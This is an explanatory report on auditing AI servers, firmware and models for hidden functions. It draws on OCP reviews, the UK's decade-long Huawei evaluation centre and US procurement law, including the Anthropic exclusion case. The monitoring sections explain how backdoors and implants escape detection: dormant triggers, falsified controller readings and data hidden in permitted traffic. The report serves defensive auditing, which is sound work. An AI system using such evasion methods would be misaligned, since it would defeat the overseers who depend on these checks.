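*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that vendors do not pass or fail a S.A.F.E. review. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report, and a confidentiality agreement usually covers the detailed one. A published report may omit unrepaired flaws that the vendor and reviewer already know about, because the vendor can leave them out for a time, typically up to 90 days. The reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withholds too much information.

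The Open Compute Project bars reviewers that are controlled by a company they audit or affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities. But the vendor still chooses and hires the reviewer, which gives the reviewer a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the vendor. An agency that needs more certainty could pay for its own review, since the project's framework allows customers to request one.

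The S.O.L.I.D. requirements, which followed in January 2026, set out for vendors what reviewers should expect to find. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, if a device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure and why.

### Watching the machine at work

Monitoring can reveal a function that neither the reviewer nor the trial caught, once that function does something observable.

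Network traffic is easiest to interpret on an isolated network, where administrators know which machines should communicate. They should investigate a GPU server that tries to contact an unfamiliar address or sends far more data than its jobs require. The NSA's implant in Syria's telephone network contacted its operators only after several months, so auditors have to keep recording traffic long after installation. An implant could also hide data inside permitted traffic, where checking destination addresses would not reveal it.

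The monitoring equipment should be separate from the server, because an intruder who takes over the server's management controller could falsify the readings it provides. The intruder can also gain lasting, hard-to-detect access to the servers the controller manages. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in management-controller firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

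Those readings can be wrong even without an intruder. When someone removes a fan from a DGX B200, the controller reports it as turning at 1,848 revolutions per minute. Monitoring software can fail too. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw that exposed hundreds of GPU servers to having their monitoring shut down by attackers who had not logged in. A gap in the records should therefore trigger its own alarm.

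Power meters outside the server can show work that nobody scheduled, such as GPUs running at full load overnight. They are much less useful for finding small circuits. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts, so a circuit that used 0.01% of that would add a tenth of a watt, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation caused by workload and temperature.

Auditors can also run the same model on fixed prompts at regular intervals and compare its answers with earlier ones. Severe damage, like the damage the Toronto researchers caused by flipping one bit in GPU memory, would be obvious. Subtler changes are a greater concern. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by Nvidia and the security company Eclypsium in which compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells tools for this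 problem, so it has an interest in publicising it.

If a hidden function changes one answer in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including an affected one. The auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. If the function responds to particular inputs, repeating the same prompts will not improve the odds. New prompts would improve them, but the auditor has no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. One solution is to run the same model on chips from another manufacturer and investigate answers that differ by more than normal rounding can explain.

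None of these methods can detect a function that is still waiting for its trigger. It sends no data and leaves the model's answers unchanged, and any power the waiting circuit uses may be too small to measure. A compromised server's records would then look the same as a clean server's, whether they covered a week or five years. If such a function is later discovered elsewhere, investigators can still search the records for signs that it had already activated.

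### When to reopen the audit

A new release is the most common reason to reopen an audit. Each DGX B200 release can include firmware for the GPU tray, power supplies, network cards and storage drives, with parts from companies including Delta, Intel, Samsung and Micron. Auditors can limit detailed review to the files that changed, but they should repeat the trial on the whole server because new firmware for one component may affect another.

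Flaws are disclosed faster than anyone can study them individually. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia announced 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU software, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Of these, 98 affected the main GPU driver package, including its firmware, and Nvidia rated 63 of those as high severity. The agency first has to find out which ones affect its versions and settings, then whether an attacker on its network could reach them.

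A flaw can also undermine earlier evidence. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, describes one that let an administrator of a server's main management controller become an administrator of the GPU tray's controller. An auditor who had treated the controllers as separate would have to reconsider who could have altered the tray. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* describes a GPU firmware setting that could let an attacker select an unsafe debug level. The only published consequence was that the device might stop working, but an auditor should check whether past attestation reports recorded the debug setting. A patch closes the flaw but doesn't show whether anyone had already exploited it, so the auditor should also search the stored logs.

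When chip production moves to a new factory, the agency needs to inspect the new chips physically. Attestation can't detect the move, because chips from both factories may run identical firmware and carry valid certificates. The agency therefore has to require notice in its contract and watch for changes in part numbers, date codes and board layouts. It can then photograph and measure samples from the new factory, and take some apart if the risk justifies the cost. It can keep its approval of units from the old factory.

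A change of ownership, such as Sage's purchase of Initio, does not alter the products already installed, but it may change who controls the next update. An audit should therefore trace who now holds the signing keys, who can direct the engineers, and which government can give orders to the owner. Until the agency has these answers, it can keep running the approved version and hold back new ones, unless the old version has a flaw too dangerous to leave unrepaired.

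## What did the UK's ten-year audit of Huawei achieve?

From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire examined the equipment that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold to UK phone and broadband operators. The centre found serious flaws and got many of them repaired. It did not get Huawei to write better software overall, and for years its reviewers could not prove that the installed equipment ran the source code they had read. The public record of its work ends with the results for 2020.

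### A centre that Huawei owned and GCHQ supervised

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Capacity Media's *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* notes that Huawei owned and paid for the centre. Huawei also employed the staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the UK intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months.

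The arrangement let Huawei show its source code to cleared reviewers without sending it outside the company. It also meant that Huawei paid the people who checked its products. According to the Taipei Times (2016), Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee heavily criticised the operation in 2013 and asked for an urgent review of how well it worked. In December 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that the review was complete (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, 2013).

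In its summary of the review, the UK Government said that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, could block appointments at the centre only through security vetting. The review recommended that GCHQ lead the selection of senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre.

The board began work in early 2014. In later years, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, BT and Vodafone. If they disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The members agreed the last two annual reports unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted the criticisms in them. This makes the findings harder to dismiss as political, though seeking agreement may have softened the wording.

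Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. They looked at its budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, but not at the quality of its technical work or at who could get into its building and computers. They found no major problem in 2019, but three reports on flaws the centre rated as low impact had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators received them.

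The following year's check exposed a weakness in the arrangement. The centre's managing director could spend money and hire people only under a letter of authority from Huawei. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing a new one. The board was satisfied that this had not affected the centre's independence, but the centre still relied on Huawei to renew the letter.

### What 39 people could examine

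The centre mainly did product evaluations, in which analysts studied one Huawei product by itself, and solution evaluations, in which they studied part of an operator's network that combined several products. The NCSC, the operators and the centre chose the priorities together, and the NCSC wanted every relevant product to have a product evaluation at least once every two years. The figures for 2020 come from the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

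| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 39 | 39 |
| Product evaluations | 42 | 24 |
| Solution evaluations | 4 | 5 |
| Other assessment reports | 8 | 1 |
| Hardware requests that Huawei delivered late | 5 of 30 | 6 of 9 |

Output fell in 2020 mainly because of the pandemic. The core work was too sensitive to do at home, and social distancing limited how many people could be in the secure building.

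Outsiders can't tell how much of the equipment the centre had examined before operators switched it on. When an MP asked about the risk of evaluating 5G equipment after deployment, the Cabinet Office replied that details of what had been evaluated were commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament.

Huawei's way of managing its software added to the centre's workload. In 2019 the UK's four mobile operators were running five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei maintained that all five came from one global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on anything other countries had learned about Huawei's products.

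The centre also took years to establish binary equivalence between Huawei's source code and the installed programs. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only the code for the features that UK operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and build tools, and it appears to have supplied the full code since 2017. The centre had verified one product by the end of 2018 and eight product builds by the end of 2019.

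For at least its first six years, the centre could not match the source code it reviewed to the equipment in use. Tests on the equipment itself were still valid, but a clean source review gave little evidence about what operators had installed. Even in 2019, each proof of a match was a special project for the UK rather than a routine result of how Huawei built its software, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would continue the work.

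### Serious flaws, with no sign of sabotage

Many of the flaws were basic. In 2019 they included default passwords, weak encryption, and errors that let an outsider overwrite a device's memory by sending it malformed data. Huawei's programmers often ignored the company's own rules for secure code. The rules banned certain unsafe functions, but in 2018 the centre found that programmers had redefined safe functions to call the banned ones. The NCSC concluded that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

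In the worst case of 2019, the centre found critical flaws in fixed broadband equipment, in code that handled data from users. The operators had to take what the board calls "extraordinary action" to contain the risk. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but the patch also added a command that switched off the product's secondary defences. The NCSC attributed this to poor repair processes and "a complete lack of security awareness".

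Anyone able to run a command like that could use it as a backdoor, whatever the programmer's reason for adding it. The centre caught the new problem because it re-examined the repair instead of accepting Huawei's word that the flaw was gone.

The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while the UK reduced the risk, as happened in 2019.

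The NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and as far as it knew, nobody had exploited them in the UK. This judgement carries some weight because the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency and could draw on evidence beyond the code. But the judgement covers only the defects the centre found. The same reviewers might have missed a well-hidden function, and most of the published findings concern software, not chips. A foreign intelligence service would also have had less reason to plant anything in products that already had so many usable flaws.

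### What "limited assurance" meant

The HCSEC Oversight Board was positive in its early years. The Taipei Times quotes the board's 2016 report as finding that threats to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board lowered its verdict to limited assurance in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018). It reported in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems, and its verdict stayed the same in 2020.

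The phrase described how confident the board was that the UK could keep managing the risks of Huawei equipment over the long term. The board explicitly did not suggest that UK networks had become more vulnerable. It could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. In an emergency, the NCSC would know enough to tell Huawei what to repair.

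The NCSC had doubts about the next version of each product because it had little confidence that Huawei knew exactly what was in a given build or could trace a flaw to its cause. Without that knowledge, a fix in one version might never reach the others, and the next release could repeat the same kind of mistake.

Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on a programme to improve its software engineering. By the end of 2019 the NCSC had not seen a credible plan for spending the money, and one product that had gone through the programme still had significant vulnerabilities. The board also recalled that Huawei had made similar commitments in 2012 without discernible improvement.

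Huawei did make progress on specific problems. Many of its circuit boards in UK networks ran an old operating system that was about to lose its maker's mainstream support. Huawei had not noticed this itself, and repairs in the networks did not start until 18 months after the NCSC raised it. By December 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25%.

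Huawei argued in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that finding so many flaws showed the system was working properly. The NCSC used almost the same words in 2020. That fairly describes the inspections, but the centre was also supposed to help Huawei improve its engineering, and a decade after it opened, the board still saw no overall improvement in quality.

### How US sanctions undermined the audit

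In May 2019 the United States added Huawei to the Entity List, its export blacklist. The listing also covered Huawei UK and therefore the centre, which then had trouble buying some of the tools it used to test Huawei's products.

Huawei began replacing American components with parts from other designers, including its own chip subsidiary. In late 2019, the centre began examining the changed products and found it would need to put more effort into analysing hardware. The NCSC still considered this manageable.

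A second US rule, in May 2020, was much harder to deal with. Companies anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that it had designed and that were made with controlled US technology. The rule also appeared to stop Huawei from sending affected equipment, designs and compiled programs to its own evaluation centre in the UK. In its analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC concluded that, as things stood, the centre could not operate effectively.

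According to Verdict, culture secretary Oliver Dowden told a parliamentary committee that the centre would continue, but acknowledged that sanctions made this difficult because it was legally part of Huawei. Moving the centre out of Huawei UK could solve this problem, and on 1 November 2020 it moved to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a separate company that Huawei owned indirectly and that was not on the Entity List.

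The change in components had no such solution. The NCSC expected Huawei either to fit general-purpose processors into products designed around its own chips, or to create new chips with design tools and factories that used little American technology. It thought the first option was risky, given Huawei's record. The second would normally take decades, and Huawei would be attempting it in a couple of years with untested tools. The centre would then have to examine the tools as well as the products, and it could not simply hire more specialists because they were in short supply. The NCSC warned that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely challenging and "may be impossible".

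It therefore stopped covering redesigned 5G equipment in its plan for managing Huawei's risks. Operators could use Huawei equipment only under such a plan, so they could not install the new products. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027. American officials had been pressing for tougher limits, and a headline in TelcoTitans' *All National Security Council (NSC) articles* called the change a retreat under US pressure. It is hard to know whether the technical problem alone would have led ministers to the same decision.

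The UK lost confidence because its evidence applied to Huawei's old designs, and it had no realistic way to collect the same evidence for the redesigned equipment. Nobody had found a hidden function in the new equipment, most of which did not exist yet.

### What happened after 2021

In its last known annual report, published in June 2021, the board expected a new telecommunications security law to improve matters, and the NCSC hoped to give better assurance in future. No later report is available to show whether either happened.

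City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to shelve publication. Work in Banbury was then continuing, but Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. In June 2024 the responsible department said the board's work had ended and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

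The company that holds the centre still exists. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a summary of official filings, lists accounts for 2024 and a routine statement from December 2025. These filings do not show whether the company's staff still evaluate equipment. Operators are removing Huawei products in stages under a legal direction. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply from the telecoms regulator, also mentions the direction.

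The secrecy makes it impossible to judge the audit's later years. Huawei equipment remained in the networks, and the centre may have carried on much as before, reporting its results only to ministers and operators, or it may have done very little.

### Illustration: how many people an AI audit would need

The centre's figures can be used to make a rough estimate of how many staff an agency would need to audit an AI system in the same way. In 2019, 39 people completed 46 product and solution evaluations, or about 1.2 each. If an AI system had 12 components that needed review, such as the GPU firmware, the driver, the management controller and the main software libraries, and each had a new release every month, the agency would have to complete 144 evaluations a year. At 1.2 per person, that would take about 120 staff.

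The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Evaluations a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly releases, at the centre's 2019 rate | 144 | 120 |
| Monthly releases, at its 2020 rate (about 0.74 per person) | 144 | 194 |
| Monthly releases, with two versions of every component in use | 288 | 240 |
| Quarterly releases, at the 2019 rate | 48 | 40 |
| Each component once every two years, at the 2019 rate | 6 | 5 |

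The last row is closest to what the NCSC asked of the centre. It looks manageable, but with monthly releases the auditors would examine one version of each component and let the next 23 through without a full evaluation.

An agency could save a lot of work by reviewing only what changed in each update. If the supplier's build were reproducible, auditors would also avoid months of checking that its programs match the source code. AI tools can search code much faster than the centre's analysts could in 2019, though people still have to check the results. If the supplier insisted that its source code stay in a secure building, the AI tools would have to run there too.

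Other factors would push the number up. Closed firmware takes longer to analyse than source code, and after a serious finding the auditors may also have to check the repair. The estimate also leaves out chip laboratories and tests of model weights, which need different specialists. The centre's rate is only approximate, because its staff also built tools and wrote assessment reports, and at one point in 2019 there were only 34 of them.

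Hiring could be a tighter limit than money. The centre had a budget for 40 staff, with two more for flexibility, but ended both years with 39. It lost six people in 2019, and the NCSC doubted that the centre could expand enough to examine Huawei's redesigned products. An agency that wanted 120 cleared specialists would be looking for three times as many people in a similar job market.

### What would work with AI suppliers

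The basic arrangement could suit an AI company that will not let its source code or model weights leave its control. The company would own the premises and pay for the work, the government would clear the staff and choose the leaders, and an outside firm would check their independence.

The agency's contract should settle several points that the UK had to argue over later. It should require the complete source code and a working copy of the build system before the first purchase, because Huawei did not supply the full code until about 2017. It should set deadlines for delivering test hardware, with consequences for missing them, because requested hardware arrived late year after year. The auditors' authority should continue until revoked, instead of expiring each December.

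The agency also has to be free to choose what the auditors examine. In 2020 a contractual matter, linked to uncertainty over the coming law, in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose. The board objected, and repeated its objection several times in its last report.

It would also be useful to examine how the supplier works. The centre learned more about future risk from Huawei's careless handling of versions and outside components than from any single flaw. An auditor could ask the same questions of an AI supplier, such as whether it knows which copies of a library are in each product and whether the library's makers will support it for as long as the agency runs the server.

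The method works poorly on trained models, because an agency cannot read the weights as code and usually cannot rebuild them. Reviewers could examine the training data and the code that processed it, but this would not reveal everything the model had learned.

The UK also had more power over Huawei than most agencies have over an AI company. Huawei wanted to keep its UK business, which had a turnover of £1.26 billion in 2019, according to City AM's *Huawei issues UK sales warning as restrictions hit hard*. It could sell there only as long as the government accepted it, yet it still took about six years after the failed test in 2011 to hand over all its code. A leading maker of AI chips has many large commercial customers, so losing one agency's orders would hurt it much less. Besides its buying power, the US government has legal powers over American suppliers that British and other allied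 agencies lack.

A lack of alternatives weakened even the UK's position. In 2020 the NCSC advised operators not to use Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment. But it was prepared to keep accepting redesigned fibre broadband equipment for a short period, though it could not guarantee that it could manage the added risk. Only one other established company supplied such equipment to the UK, and the NCSC thought that depending on that company alone would be more dangerous. An agency whose models run only on one company's processors would face a similar choice if an audit went badly.

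Excluding a supplier also gives it less reason to cooperate while its products are still in use. Huawei's UK turnover had fallen to £188.2 million by 2024, about 15% of the 2019 figure, so it had far less business to protect by paying for a demanding audit of equipment it had already sold.

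## What do law and policy require agencies to check?

US law requires intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI they use, keep DeepSeek off their national security systems and weigh the risks of what they buy. No public law requires them to take a chip apart, read a supplier's source code or search a model for hidden functions before using it. Classified rules may go further, but the published rules mostly control who may sell to the government. In 2026 the Defense Department excluded a supplier without finding anything hidden in its product.

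### What Congress required for 2026

The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Its Title LXVI has four sections on AI.

Section 6603 comes closest to requiring an audit. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer the Director of National Intelligence picks, must set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", including benchmarks for performance, safety and trustworthiness. The chief AI officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test a model before they acquire it. The section's example uses are machine translation and recognising objects in images. A model with a dormant backdoor could score as well on such benchmarks as a clean one. The officer could interpret "trustworthiness" to include a search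 for backdoors, though the section does not mention one.

Under section 6602, the head of each agency must track how well its AI performs, whether the agency bought it or built it. The intelligence community's chief information officer must write template contract terms that address rights to technical data and reduce dependence on proprietary information. If these terms secured access to source code, build tools and training records, they would help an auditor more than most benchmarks would. Agency heads must consider the terms but don't have to use them.

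The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* goes further than the act. It says tracking should include at least the origin of training data where that information is readily available, continued testing in real-world conditions, conditions for retraining or retiring a system, and monitoring after the contract award. It adds that agencies should seek to evaluate a model's training data, labelling methods and weights before adopting it. Such an evaluation would be a real audit of the model, but the committees behind the act express it only as their "sense", which is advice.

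The other two sections concern foreign states. Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage, including the points in the supply chain where an adversary could compromise a system. Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for removing DeepSeek from the agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. Section 6604 covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", which leaves it unclear whether an agency could run DeepSeek's downloadable weights inside another company's product.

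The NSA and several other intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department, so the defence sections of the same act also bind them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises these sections. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for all of the department's AI, covering risks including counterfeit parts, poisoned training data and unauthorised access. Section 1513 requires the department to set physical and cybersecurity standards for AI purchases. These could eventually oblige suppliers to show how they protect a product's contents, depending on what the department writes.

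| Section | Who must act | What they must produce | Deadline | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6601 | NSA director | Guidance against theft and sabotage of AI | None | None known under this section |
| 6602 | Intelligence community's chief information officer | List of AI systems that other agencies could reuse | 18 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| 6602 | The same officer | Model contract terms | None | None known |
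| 6603 | Chief AI officer or another designated officer | Testing standards | None | None known |
| 6604 | Director of National Intelligence | Rules for removing DeepSeek | 16 February 2026 | None known |
| 1512 | Secretary of Defense | Cybersecurity policy for AI | 16 June 2026 | None known |
| 1513 | Secretary of Defense | Security requirements for buying AI | Progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 | None known |

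Officials may have met their deadlines by issuing the rules in classified form or sending them only to Congress, but without published documents, outsiders cannot tell what the agencies now test for. There is also some doubt about who would write the testing standards. In July 2026, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that it was unclear whether anyone was serving as the intelligence community's chief AI officer.

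### The bills for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence act on 8 December 2026. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes the new intelligence act as Division F. At the time of the release, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

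According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 612 of the earlier Senate committee version would extend the DeepSeek rule to every product or service from Chinese companies on three US government lists, including the Entity List. It would also stop agencies from buying certain information technology made in China, or anything from a company connected to the Chinese government, until they complete a security assessment.

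The law would require agencies to make that assessment before buying a product, depending on where the product came from. An agency that bought a server assembled in Texas would not need an assessment under this section, even if no outsider had ever reviewed the server's firmware. Agencies might also have trouble applying the rule to parts inside another brand's product, as with the Initio chips.

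Other parts of the Senate bill would help outside researchers more than agency auditors. The NSA's AI Security Center would give companies and academics a test-bed for studying AI security, including by testing models before deployment. The NSA would also have to judge whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose works for flaws in AI.

Federal News Network reports that the House committee's bill would put the chief AI officer's post into law and increase funding for advanced models. The "audits" in the article's headline are financial. Negotiators can drop committee proposals, as they did with the House's reforms to open-source intelligence the year before.

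### Standing rules on supply-chain risk

NIST's main guide to the subject, Special Publication 800-161, advises organisations to identify their critical suppliers, put security terms in contracts and plan for a supplier's failure. NIST's guidance does not automatically apply to national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the rules for those and draws on NIST's catalogue of security controls.

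One control in that catalogue, SR-10, calls for inspecting components for signs of tampering. The agency decides which components to inspect, how often, and what would justify an extra inspection. It could satisfy the control by photographing a few circuit boards each year or by sending chips to a laboratory with an electron microscope.

The intelligence agencies also have their own directive, ICD 731, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2013, long before agencies began buying language models. It requires them to manage risks to the integrity, trustworthiness and authenticity of products they buy for critical missions. For each such purchase, officials consider how much the mission depends on the product, who might attack its supply chain and where it is vulnerable. A laboratory's findings could help them judge where it is vulnerable, but the directive does not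 prescribe any technical test.

### Powers to exclude a supplier

Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from buying equipment that relies on telecommunications or video surveillance products from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Agencies also may not hire contractors that use those products. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it uses, but under federal purchasing rules it only has to search information it already has, and doesn't need an internal or outside audit. From December 2027, a similar ban will cover electronics containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

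Other laws let officials choose which companies to exclude. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council that can recommend exclusions across the government. The act also lets the Director of National Intelligence order them for intelligence agencies. The first public order of this kind, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software. Another part of the act, 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. An older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, gives the Secretary of Defense a similar power over the department's national security systems.

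Both laws include hidden functionality in their definitions of supply-chain risk, describing it as the risk that someone may "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Because the definitions cover what someone may do, officials do not have to show that anyone has done it. The wording differs in two ways that later mattered. The older law covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the 2018 act covers "any person" who might sabotage or "manipulate" a product.

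| Rule | What someone has to establish | Must anyone examine the product? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST control SR-10 | Whether chosen components show tampering | Yes, but the agency chooses which and how often |
| ICD 731 | How critical, threatened and vulnerable a purchase is | No set method |
| Section 889 | Whether equipment from five named companies is present | No |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | A risk that any person may sabotage or manipulate the product | No |
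| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert the system | No |
| Section 6604 | Whether DeepSeek's application is present | Only enough to find it |

An agency can apply rules based on a supplier's identity in an afternoon, and these rules protect against hidden functions that no laboratory could find. But they don't protect against an intruder in a trusted company's build system, as happened at SolarWinds.

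### The exclusion of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its contractual restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that the company was a supply-chain risk under both exclusion laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), this led to two cases, one in Washington over the 2018 act and one in California over the older law.

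According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract. He called the model a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors" and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation.

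Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the department's record to explain how such a backdoor would work. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

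During the case, the government stopped relying on the claim of access to deployed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and that it could no longer trust the company after its "hostile" statements to the press. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Before March 2026, the department had recorded no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

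On 27 August, Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She held that the older law was aimed at covert acts, not at open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The department had also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, a post Michael did not hold. The record also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, although the law required the department to consider them and explain to Congress why they would not work.

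In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the determination. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. The majority found "ample support" for the decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)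 reports that the department's reasons in this case, too, came largely from an under secretary's memorandum.

The laws' different wording may partly explain the disagreement. An American company in a contract dispute is clearly a "person" but hard to describe as an "adversary", and "manipulate" can cover more than sabotage. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

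Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it. Until then, the department can keep removing Claude under the 2018 act.

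### Whether a technical finding was needed

Neither court required the department to find a hidden function in Claude. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 act, a reasonable fear of what the supplier might do is enough. Lin wanted a concrete reason to suspect covert sabotage, which an intelligence report about the company could presumably have supplied without any laboratory work.

The government is right that a developer that trains every new version of a model could hide something in it, and that current tests might well miss it. But this is also true of the department's other AI suppliers, so it doesn't explain why the government treated only Anthropic as a risk. That decision depended on a judgement about the company's intentions, which no examination of the model's weights could have confirmed or refuted.

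The exclusion also had little to do with what ended up in the department's systems. A law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, reports that government lawyers told the California court the designation under the older law would not have stopped a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. If Anthropic were a saboteur, code written by Claude would be an obvious way into those systems.

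### Proposals to bar Chinese models

The same act that covers DeepSeek on intelligence systems also restricts the Defense Department. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1532 prohibits the department from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran or North Korea generally. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence.

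Two House committee chairmen have recommended going further by barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in November 2026 (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

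In the government's own tests, DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than leading American ones, which gives some support for caution. A ban on Chinese models would also protect against backdoors that nobody knows how to find. But it would exclude every Chinese model regardless of test results and still allow American models with the same weaknesses.

Enforcing it would require better records than most buyers have. A company can download a Chinese model, train it further and sell the result under its own name. An agency would have to learn which model the product started from, and a contractor might not know which models its suppliers use. A bill of materials for AI could record this, but only if each company in the chain reported it honestly.

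### The outside auditors due by 31 December

In September 2026, AI companies signed with President Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The December Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips, and several of the six have models running on classified networks.

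The published terms suggest that the audits will cover companies' internal controls rather than their products. Nothing public requires the auditors to inspect chips, read firmware or test model weights for backdoors. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but companies will have to choose their auditors a month earlier.

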